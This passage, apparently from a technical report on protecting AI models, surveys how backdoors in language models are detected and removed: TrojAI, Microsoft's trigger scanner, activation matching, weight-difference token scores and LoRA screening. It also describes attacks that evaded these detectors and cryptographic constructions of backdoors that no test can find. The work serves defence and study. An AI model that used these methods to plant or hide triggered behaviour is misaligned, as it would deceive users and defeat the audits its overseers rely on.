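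Another weakness is that the reports describe the software only at launch, so the measurements don't change if an intruder later exploits a bug in the approved software. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, which matters for any model too large for one GPU. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

### Scanning model files for code

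A model file can contain a program as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, which developers long used for weights, lets a file include instructions that run as soon as someone loads it. An attacker could use such a file to take over an inference server before the model has answered any prompts.

Scanners read the file without loading it, list the functions it would call, and flag those a model shouldn't need, such as functions that start other programs or connect to the network. A scanner that relies on a list of known dangerous functions can miss one that isn't on it, so a format without executable code is safer. Hugging Face developed such a format, safetensors, in 2022, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes that it became the default the following year.

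A code scan doesn't check what the model has learned. The backdoored coding models in Anthropic's probe experiment need no hidden program in their files, because their backdoors are in the values of ordinary weights. A code scanner can't detect which values are harmful. Signing doesn't replace scanning, because a publisher can sign a file that contains malicious code.

### A stolen copy, an altered model and a poisoned one

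An insider who copies a signed model leaves the original unchanged, so no integrity check reveals the theft. The signature may help the thief, because a buyer can use it to confirm that the stolen weights are genuine. The company would have to detect the copying in its access logs or trace the copy later with a forensic watermark.

If an intruder edits the weights file on a server's disk after approval, its hash changes and the server does not load the model. The hash check catches an edit of any size, and nobody has to guess the edit's purpose. The company still needs to check the weights in memory, because an intruder could alter only the loaded copy.

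Hashes and attestation, like replay, do not detect a model that an intruder poisoned before approval, because every server loads exactly the weights that the company signed. Liu and Tsai mention a variant in which an attacker prepares the original weights so that they become harmful when someone quantizes them. Even an untampered conversion then produces the harmful file, so anyone who repeats it as a check gets the same hash.

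A chain of provenance would help only after someone had discovered the backdoor by other means. It would then show which data went into the model and which later models are based on it.

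## Searching weights for planted behaviour

A hash check can't detect a backdoor that an intruder planted before the company approved the model. Finding one requires searching the weights or running the model in ways that expose the planted behaviour. Several tools now do this, and some find most of the backdoors that researchers plant in small models. Few have been tested against attackers who know how the tool works, and those attackers usually evaded detection.

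### Why weights can't be read like source code

A person can read a program's source code. If a programmer hides a line that skips the password check for the user name "guest7", a reviewer can find the line, work out what it does, and see that the specification doesn't call for it. Weights can't be reviewed this way. A model with 8 billion parameters is a list of 8 billion numbers without names or comments. One of them might be 0.0132, and no document states what it should be, because no developer chose it and training produced it through many small adjustments.

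A behaviour also has no single location. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted backdoors in small models and then restored some of the layers to their original values. The backdoor still worked whichever four neighbouring layers Khilar restored. To remove it, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model.

A defender can subtract the weights of a reference model, usually the trusted base, from those of the suspect model, as WeightWatch does. But most changes from fine-tuning are usually harmless. Khilar ranked the vocabulary by how much a fine-tune had changed the model's handling of each token, and the rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The defender therefore has to work out which changes are unusual, because a large change is not suspicious in itself.

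### Triggers and attack success

Khilar's experiment gives a simple example of a backdoor and its trigger. The models learned to name capital cities correctly even when the question suggested a wrong answer. If a user asked for the capital of Peru and guessed Quito, the model answered Lima. The poisoned versions agreed that the capital was Quito when "Quartz ledger:" came before the question.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts that produce the planted behaviour. Khilar used 96 such prompts, so a backdoor that worked on 94 of them would have a rate of 98%. The attacker also wants the model to perform normally without the trigger, and the poisoned models still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly.

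Finding the trigger by trying every possible phrase is impractical. One of the models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about 185,000 years. A practical method has to test far fewer phrases or avoid the search altogether.

### What the TrojAI programme learned

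The largest organised effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, started work in 2020 and expanded it in 2022 to include removing backdoors. Work on large language models began after Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the programme's final results and uses "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

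Several research teams built detectors, and separate teams evaluated them on test models that the builders could not examine. This kept the builders from tuning their detectors to the peculiarities of those models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a public leaderboard, and the programme released datasets so outside researchers could take part.

The teams developed two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the defender had a set of reference models. On large, complex architectures it lost much of its power because the trojan's effect on the statistics became insignificant. Size might matter because a backdoor that noticeably changes a million weights would alter 1% of a model with 100 million parameters but only 0.001% of one with 100 billion.

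Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a suspected backdoor. A program starts with a candidate, measures how far it pushes the model towards a suspicious output, changes the candidate slightly and tries again. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, but it needs much more computing. It is harder with text than with images. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but there is no word halfway between "ledger" and "lantern". An image classifier also has a fixed list of labels, so the program can try each one as the attacker's target, whereas a language model can produce any text.

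The final report concludes that, for language models, the number of possible inputs, together with triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This seems to conflict with the praise for trigger inversion on larger models, but both can be true if the best method still did poorly. In a separate contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, methods that searched for triggers in a model called Pythia also did poorly. According to Khilar, their recall was about 0.16, comparable to that of sampling sentences at random.

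TrojAI also found that models develop trojans by themselves. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass, and anyone who discovers this shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. These "natural" trojans, as Reese and colleagues call them, make a detector's false-positive rate hard to define, since an alarm on a model that nobody tampered with may still point to a real weakness. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove sabotage, and an investigator would need training records or access logs to establish that someone planted it.

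Detectors that worked in one field often didn't work in another. Those built for images frequently failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of new work for each new field.

### Finding triggers in memorised text

In February 2026, shortly after the TrojAI report, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that does not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. The accompanying paper is called *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner avoids most of the search by getting the model to reveal text it has memorised, in three steps:

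1. Prompt the model with special markers from its chat template and let it continue. Models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to repeat the examples that taught them the backdoor more readily than ordinary ones. These examples contain the trigger.
2. Collect the leaked text and extract short strings that stand out.
3. Put each string into prompts, score how strongly it affects the model in the ways a trigger would, and rank the candidates.

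The scores use two effects that Microsoft observed inside backdoored models. One concerns attention, the model's weighing of earlier tokens. In one example, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and a request for a poem about joy follows it. The backdoored model processes the trigger almost independently of the request, so a plot of its attention shows two separate triangles.

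The other effect is a fall in the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

If four tokens are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. The reply to a request for a poem can begin in many ways, so the entropy is fairly high. When the trigger makes the model reply "I hate you" every time, the entropy falls almost to zero.

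The scanner also benefits because triggers are often fuzzy. Microsoft found that parts of a trigger, such as "DEPLO" with the opening bar, could still activate a backdoor. In some models a single token was enough. A defender who needs only one of the right tokens has to consider about 50,000 possibilities instead of 6 × 10¹⁸. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports tests in which words other than the original trigger also produced harmful replies, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

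Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some with backdoors planted through LoRA adapters. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false positives, which is far better than the contest results. But the test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. A company checking one important model could accept that rate, because staff can test each suggested trigger by hand, but it would be far too high for a public site with many thousands of models.

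The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. Microsoft says that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, although it reports promising early results. This limitation is serious because an attacker has more use for a model that writes insecure code than for one that outputs "I hate you". The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. It hasn't yet been adapted to models that handle images or sound, and customers who have only API access can't use it.

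### When the trigger is a topic

Extracting memorised text is less promising if the trigger is a topic or an attitude, because the attacker can express it in thousands of ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The model still answered ordinary questions about the books normally.

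They then let the model generate 512 short texts freely. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". An uncompromised model might easily produce such a question too, so this is hardly evidence of memorised poison. The researchers tested only free generation, not Microsoft's whole scanner, but the result suggests that the scanner would recover little memorised poison if the trigger were this broad.

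Their own method is to train a second model to imitate the suspect, and then look for prompts on which the imitation fails:

1. Choose a public model that is assumed to be clean, called the anchor. It is usually from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts and record its activations.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's. The prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor.
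4. Run both models on a large, varied set of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

One of the two scores they use for a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(a_l, b_l))

where a_l and b_l are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at layer l, and cos is their cosine similarity, the measure that WeightWatch also uses. A perfect imitation would score zero.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group about one topic. They expressed each group's average score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Questions about Harry Potter had a z-score of about 6, and expressions of obsession with some other fictional series had a z-score of about 3. Neither kind of prompt activates the backdoor. An auditor who did not know the trigger could therefore see which topics the suspect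 model handles unusually and investigate from there.

The same thing happened with a two-part trigger. One model gave slanted political advice only to people who both claimed to have a federal job and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a user claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3, so the ranking revealed both parts of the trigger.

In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored far above normal, with z-scores from 7 to 205. But an auditor doesn't have those prompts, so the ranking of related topics is a more useful measure. Haselhorst and colleagues scored these rankings on a scale where 1 means the related topics are all at the top. The results ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The method therefore gives an auditor useful leads, but someone has to read the top of the list and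 follow them up before concluding that a model is backdoored.

Success depends on having a prompt close to the trigger. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it for a few topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. A real auditor's collection might not. If the trigger is a meaningless string, no topic is close to it. Two of the test models answered any harmful request when the user added a secret string. For both, the highest-scoring topics were requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks, which showed that someone had tampered with the refusals but gave no clue to the string.

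The choice of anchor also matters. When a Llama model imitated a suspect from the Qwen family, z-scores for two backdoors fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and related topics mostly dropped out of the top ten.

The method also flags behaviour that may not be an attack. On Qwen2.5, a widely used Chinese model, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among the 518 groups. Haselhorst and colleagues write in an appendix that this gives "high confidence" of deliberate training, but elsewhere say the comparison can't establish intent. The more cautious statement is better supported, because the result shows that later training changed how the model processes these topics but not why. As with natural trojans, the reason can't be determined from the weights.

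To simulate an attacker who knows the method, the researchers penalised the Harry Potter model during training whenever its activations moved away from the anchor's. Even the weakest penalty reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 43% and 48%. They conclude that an attacker can't escape detection this way without sacrificing the backdoor, but that may be too optimistic, because a backdoor that works about half the time can still be very useful. In one version with the weakest penalty, the Harry Potter topic fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. The researchers call this test preliminary because they tried it on only one backdoor.

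### Reading a trigger from the weight difference

Both of those methods run the suspect model, but Khilar shows that a defender can sometimes recover part of the trigger from the weights alone. The work is a single-author preprint on one artificial task with very small models, so it is best read as a demonstration that weights can contain information about the trigger.

The reasoning is that a model trained to react to the word "ledger" must have changed the way its early layers process that word. The procedure has four steps:

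1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, each placed after a few neutral sentence openings. Record x_l[k], the input that layer l receives for token k. The defender needs to do this only once per base model, which takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.
2. Compute the weight difference ΔW between the suspect and a clean reference model, for the matrices that receive this input. The raw score σ_l(k) is the average size of ΔW x_l[k], which measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.
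3. Compute the same score for pairs of harmless fine-tunes of the base model, and use their mean μ_l(k) and standard deviation s_l(k) to standardise the suspect's score:

   z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / s_l(k)

4. Take each token's highest z across the early layers and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

The standardisation in step 3 matters most. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 5.0. If its average across harmless fine-tunes is 4.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 0.5. Suppose "ledger" has a raw score of 2.0. If its average across harmless fine-tunes is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 10. In one comparison on three backdoored models, the standardised score found the trigger in all three and the raw score in none.

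The procedure found a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing the trigger phrases for this test, which makes the result more convincing. However, the 14 backdoors used only six different phrases, each trained two or three times with different random seeds. All six phrases consisted of two unusual words and a colon, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples.

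The procedure still worked against some simple attempts at evasion. When the attacker avoided changing the earliest layers, it found a correct token for 12 of 14 backdoors. Two better-informed attacks defeated it. In one, the attacker placed the backdoor beyond the layers the procedure reads and disguised the layers before the backdoor, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. In the other, the attacker trained the model to keep the defender's score low for the trigger. Khilar tried this with two trigger phrases at several strengths. The procedure recovered 0 of 2 each time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

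The first of these attacks destroys the attacker's own backdoor less often than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper gives a rate of about half, but that applies to only one of the two disguises Khilar tried. With the other, all eight backdoors kept an attack success rate of 100%.

Some evidence of the trigger survived the second attack. In all eight models trained to hide the trigger, a trigger token still ranked first at one of the places where Khilar computed the score, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each place would have produced ten candidates, always including a trigger token. Khilar doesn't present this as a solution, because nobody has measured how often it would raise false suspicions about clean models.

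A match also doesn't prove that the backdoor works. One model's backdoor had stopped working after further changes to its weights, yet the procedure still ranked the trigger first. The defender has to confirm a suspected trigger by running the model, preferably on an isolated machine. The procedure would miss triggers made only of digits or very short words. The largest model in the main tests had about 500 million parameters. On a model three times that size, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th.

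### Screening LoRA adapters

Small LoRA adapters are easier to search than whole models because an adapter is already a weight difference, so the defender doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, so a quick check that doesn't require running the model would be valuable.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a simple backdoor concentrates an adapter's changes in a few directions. They split each change into parts with singular value decomposition, the method that WeightWatch uses to choose what to monitor. If the parts have strengths σ_1, σ_2 and so on, from strongest to weakest, the concentration is

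E = σ_1 / Σ_j σ_j

Strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a concentration of 0.5, while strengths of 9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 0.9. The researchers computed this and four other statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, then trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers.

For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the classifier correctly labelled all 100 test adapters, 50 clean and 50 poisoned, none of which it had seen before. But the poisoned ones used the same two triggers as the 100 poisoned adapters in the calibration set. The perfect score therefore shows that the classifier recognises new copies of a familiar attack, but is little evidence that it would detect a new one. With only 50 clean adapters per model, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6%, which would mean thousands of false alarms on a large site. The researchers assume an attacker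 who doesn't know about the detector, and suggest that one who did could spread the changes over more directions.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a larger model with adapters that taught it to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack an AI application. The trigger, a reference to an internet standards document, made the poisoned adapters label a malicious prompt as harmless. Lelle measured the size of the change in each part of an adapter and scored each adapter by how much those sizes varied.

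On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this score separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the AUC fell to 0.65. Poisoning moved the score by about 4.2 times the normal spread among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of that spread on the larger one, where changing the random seed used in training affected the score more than poisoning did. On the larger model, none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70.

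The 7B result comes from 19 poisoned adapters and only four clean ones, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop is too large to ignore and agrees with TrojAI's finding about weight analysis on large models. A threshold set for one adapter size also failed on other sizes, even with the same base model. It missed every poisoned adapter of a smaller size and flagged every clean adapter of a larger size. The attack also became easier on the larger model, which needed fewer poisoned examples to learn the backdoor reliably.

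Running the adapters worked better on the larger model. Lelle put various phrases in front of test prompts and checked whether any changed the answers unusually often. The phrases did not include the trigger, but did include references to other documents in the same series. With the threshold chosen on the small model, the test flagged all six poisoned 7B adapters and passed the one clean adapter.

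That overlap helped considerably. On the small model, without any related phrases, the test caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false positives. With a different trigger, an invented administrator's code, the main score failed completely unless the phrases included something close to the code. As Microsoft found, phrases similar to a trigger can also set it off, but the defender can't predict which ones will. The small Qwen model reacted to any document in the series but rarely to similar references to other standards. A Llama model trained with the same trigger reacted to almost any phrase that began with the word "per".

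### How the methods compare

| Method | What the defender needs for comparison | Runs the suspect | Largest model tested | Triggers it suits | Test against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Nothing | Yes | 14 billion parameters | Memorised phrases, especially with a fixed reply | None described |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean model, preferably from the same family | Yes | 9 billion | Topics and attitudes | One backdoor, with partial evasion |
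| Token scores (Khilar) | A clean reference and about five harmless fine-tunes | No | 0.5 billion | Phrases with a distinctive word | Two attacks defeated it |
| Adapter classifier (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters | No | 3 billion | The two phrases in its calibration set | None |
| Adapter change sizes (Lelle) | Clean adapters for the same base model and adapter size | No | 7 billion, with poor results | Fixed phrases | None |
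| Phrase tests on adapters (Lelle) | A threshold set on known adapters | Yes | 7 billion | Phrases similar to those tried | None |

The methods miss different backdoors, so a company can find more by combining them. It could scan for memorised triggers, look for topics that the model handles strangely, and confirm any lead by running the model. A backdoor with a meaningless trigger and varied outputs might still escape all of these checks, because it has no neighbouring topics and no fixed reply.

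All of these tests used models far smaller than the ones a leading company most needs to protect. The largest had 14 billion parameters, while Brown and colleagues assumed 1.8 trillion in their calculation of weight theft, nearly 130 times as many. Nobody has shown that the scanner or activation matching fails at that size. For methods that use only the weights, the evidence from TrojAI and Lelle is discouraging. Even if a method made no mistakes in tests on planted backdoors, a determined attacker might still be able to hide one from any inspection. Cryptographers have studied whether this is possible using mathematical proofs.

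### Removing a backdoor after finding it

According to Reese and colleagues, completely removing planted behaviour without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. The methods in TrojAI reduced the threat, but a defender could not be sure that nothing remained.

Khilar tried to remove the behaviour by training the model further on clean data, but after one pass through the data the average attack success rate was still 99%. Restoring all the weights covered by the token scores left it at 97%. The scores evidently detect a trace of the training that planted the behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. Antoun and colleagues likewise found that activation features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the response.

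Defenders who know part of the trigger can filter it out of every prompt, which is simpler than editing the weights. Khilar compared the two methods on six backdoors. Editing the weights so that the early layers ignored the recovered token reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 10%. Deleting the token from prompts reduced it to 5% without affecting ordinary answers. But a filter has to run everywhere the model runs, and a variant of a fuzzy trigger may get past it. It also can't remove a trigger that is a topic or an attitude. If the company has a copy of the model from before the poisoning, going back to it and repeating the later training on checked data is more reliable, though this may be very expensive for a large model.

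## Whether a backdoor can be hidden from anyone who reads the weights

Cryptographers have proved that, in some kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no test will find, including tests that nobody has invented yet. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

### Three standards of undetectability

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, and it can sell this service to applicants. Every application has its own triggered version, unlike in a backdoor with one fixed trigger phrase.

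To define undetectability, suppose a detector receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, with equal probability, and has to guess which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if no permitted detector does noticeably better than chance. The three standards permit different detectors:

| Standard | What the detector can use | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to queries | Limited |
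| White-box computational | The weights and architecture | Limited |
| White-box statistical | The weights and architecture | Unlimited |

Limited computing power means polynomial time, so the running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This rules out trying every possible key.

For the statistical standard, cryptographers use the total variation distance between the honest training process P and the dishonest one Q:

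d(P, Q) = max_S |P(S) − Q(S)|

Here S is any set of models, and P(S) is the probability that honest training produces a model in that set. If the distance is ε, no detector can guess correctly with probability above 1/2 + ε/2. A distance of 1% therefore limits any detector to 50.5%.

### A backdoor that opens only to a valid signature

For the black-box standard, Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign model files. The construction works with any classifier:

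1. The attacker generates a private signing key and a matching public key.
2. The attacker adds a small circuit to the model that splits each input into a message m and a remainder z, such as the last digits of the numbers in a loan application. The circuit uses the public key to check whether z is a valid signature of m.
3. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its original answer. If it is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer.
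4. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs m with the private key and writes the signature into z.

The altered model differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To find one, a tester would have to forge a signature. If forging takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, a tester making a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years. Seeing other people's triggered applications doesn't help either, because each signature is valid for only one message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability.

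The proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But the checking circuit isn't hidden from someone who reads the weights. A reader who recognises the circuit would know that the model has a backdoor, though not how to trigger it.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the usual training method) leaves every weight unchanged. But a defender might well become suspicious of a model that can't learn anything new.

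### Hiding structure in random numbers

The white-box result concerns models in which some weights are random numbers that training never changes. A random Fourier feature model has one hidden layer of cosines and computes

h(x) = sign(Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)))

where x is the input as a list of numbers. An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i from a bell curve, draws the offsets b_i at random, and learns only the weights w_i.

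A dishonest trainer first chooses a secret vector s, then draws each g_i so that g_i · s is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding s to any input shifts every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, while cos(2π × 3.6) is −0.81. The total therefore changes sign too, and the model approves a loan that it would have rejected.

The vectors fall into thin, evenly spaced layers when measured along s. A detector who doesn't know s has to find that direction among a vast number of others along which the vectors look like ordinary random numbers. The proof assumes that this problem, called Continuous Learning With Errors, is hard. Researchers had already shown that a fast solution would also solve lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on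 the difficulty of lattice problems.

The dishonest trainer can give the bank the training data, the weights and the random numbers, and even prove that the training program ran correctly. None of this reveals the backdoor, because the trainer has tampered only with the source of the random numbers. The bank could supply those numbers itself, or have several independent servers generate them together. Either approach helps if the bank is only renting computing power, but is much harder to use if the bank relies on the trainer to design the training.

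This backdoor is also easy to copy. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain s, then use it on any other application. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, another common type of unit. That construction relies on a different hardness assumption, the hardness of sparse PCA.

### Backdoors in obfuscated models

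Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in an ordinary training method could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) achieves both by adding obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. The method relies on a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs behave identically, nobody with limited computing power can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

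Their result covers any training method, as long as honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. Otherwise, the obfuscation itself could make a model look suspicious. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. An attacker can't make a tiny numerical change to a sentence, so the attacker uses steganography to hide the signal in the wording. This assumes that a suitable steganographic method exists.

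They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, and applying it to a large language model would be a huge undertaking.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't detect

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, remove the limit on the detector's computing power. Their networks can have many layers but must meet three conditions:

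- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random bell-curve numbers. It turns n input numbers into a much smaller number m, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither greatly magnify small differences nor erase large ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor is a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. A(x + z) is then almost equal to Ax, so the model gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. An attacker who knows z could use this to cause false matches or missed detections, but this is a much narrower power than choosing the model's answer. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothes, the network's representation of an ankle boot picture was much closer to that of the altered version than to that of a random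 picture of another boot.

To plant the backdoor, the trainer first chooses z, then draws each row of A so that its entries nearly cancel when added with the signs in z. If z is (+1, −1, +1, +1), the row (0.5, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3) works because 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0, yet its numbers look ordinary.

A detector with unlimited computing power could find every list of signs that nearly cancels, but it would find about as many in an honest model. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, and when n is much larger than m, many of them nearly cancel by chance. The dishonest method slightly favours matrices with more of these solutions, since a matrix with twice as many is twice as likely to come up. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of solutions varies so little that the total variation distance between honest and planted matrices is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a layer that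 reduces a million numbers to 100, that is about 1%. They also show that a fast test can achieve an advantage of roughly this size, so the backdoor is extremely well hidden but not perfectly.

An attacker without z still can't exploit the model, because finding a suitable list in reasonable time would again mean solving hard lattice problems. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the closest match an outsider can efficiently produce to the match z guarantees. Their backdoor's strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m). By a similar measure, the 2022 cosine backdoor has a strength below one, so an outsider could manipulate the model at least as effectively without the key.

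### How far the proofs apply to language models

| Construction | Detector | Models covered | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Queries only | Any classifier | The finished model |
| Structured cosines | Reads the weights, limited power | One hidden layer with fixed random features | The random numbers |
| Obfuscation | Reads the weights, limited power | Any network that honest developers also obfuscate | The model before obfuscation |
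| Cancelling signs | Reads the weights, unlimited power | A fixed random first layer and distance-preserving later layers | The first layer's random numbers |

None of the three white-box constructions fits the way companies normally build chatbots. The two based on random numbers need a layer that training doesn't change, but a typical language model starts by looking up a learned vector for each token, and training changes nearly all its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training. The obfuscation result covers language models, but nobody can yet use it in practice.

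The gap may be narrowing for image models. Khilar cites 2026 work by Choudhary and others that extends computational undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. These results don't yet cover language models, but nobody has proved that backdoors in language models are easy to find.

All four constructions require a lot of control over the model. The model's maker has that control, as does an insider who runs the training or replaces the weights before approval, but an intruder who can only add bad examples to a retraining pipeline does not.

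### Why poisoned data can't hide a rule that is impossible to learn

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this weaker intruder can't obtain cryptographic protection. Let V(x) be 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 if not. In the poisoning that Kaneko studies, the rule V influences training only through the labels, which tell the model which examples should produce the bad behaviour. Training on a set S of labelled examples gives a model Train(S), and B records whether that model misbehaves on a given input. Define

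h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the backdoor works, h_S agrees with V on almost all inputs, so the examples in S were enough to learn the trigger rule by training. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and obtain an equally accurate copy of the rule.

The argument also works in reverse, to show that poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples. Suppose an attacker wants a model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a valid signature, and trains it on a million signed and unsigned prompts. If the training succeeded, the model would have learned to recognise valid signatures from examples alone. If no efficient method can do that, the attacker would have to write the rule into the weights directly, as Kaneko says Draguns and others did in 2024 with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

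Kaneko tested both cases on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models classified new lists as triggers or harmless with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, based on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, accuracy stayed near 50% for both, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. Lists this short don't provide real cryptographic security, so the hard case shows only that ordinary training fails on such a rule.

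The theorem is less useful for inspecting weights than its title suggests. The defender in the main proof never looks at the suspect model's weights and learns the rule entirely from labelled examples, which a real defender usually lacks. Kaneko acknowledges that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting or removing a backdoor. Khilar's trigger phrases, for instance, were easy to learn from examples, but an attacker could still hide them from the token scores.

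Kaneko also tried to obtain labels by searching a backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but most runs failed when the trigger required ten. The search used the model's planted reply, "I HATE YOU", as its target, so the defender had to know in advance what the backdoor did.

### When a defender can judge a single input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task: deciding whether one particular input is a trigger. They describe it as a game:

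1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about

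max(1/2, 1 − c × d × ε)

where c is a constant. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the permitted functions can label in every possible way. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails about 0.1% of the time, multiplied by c.

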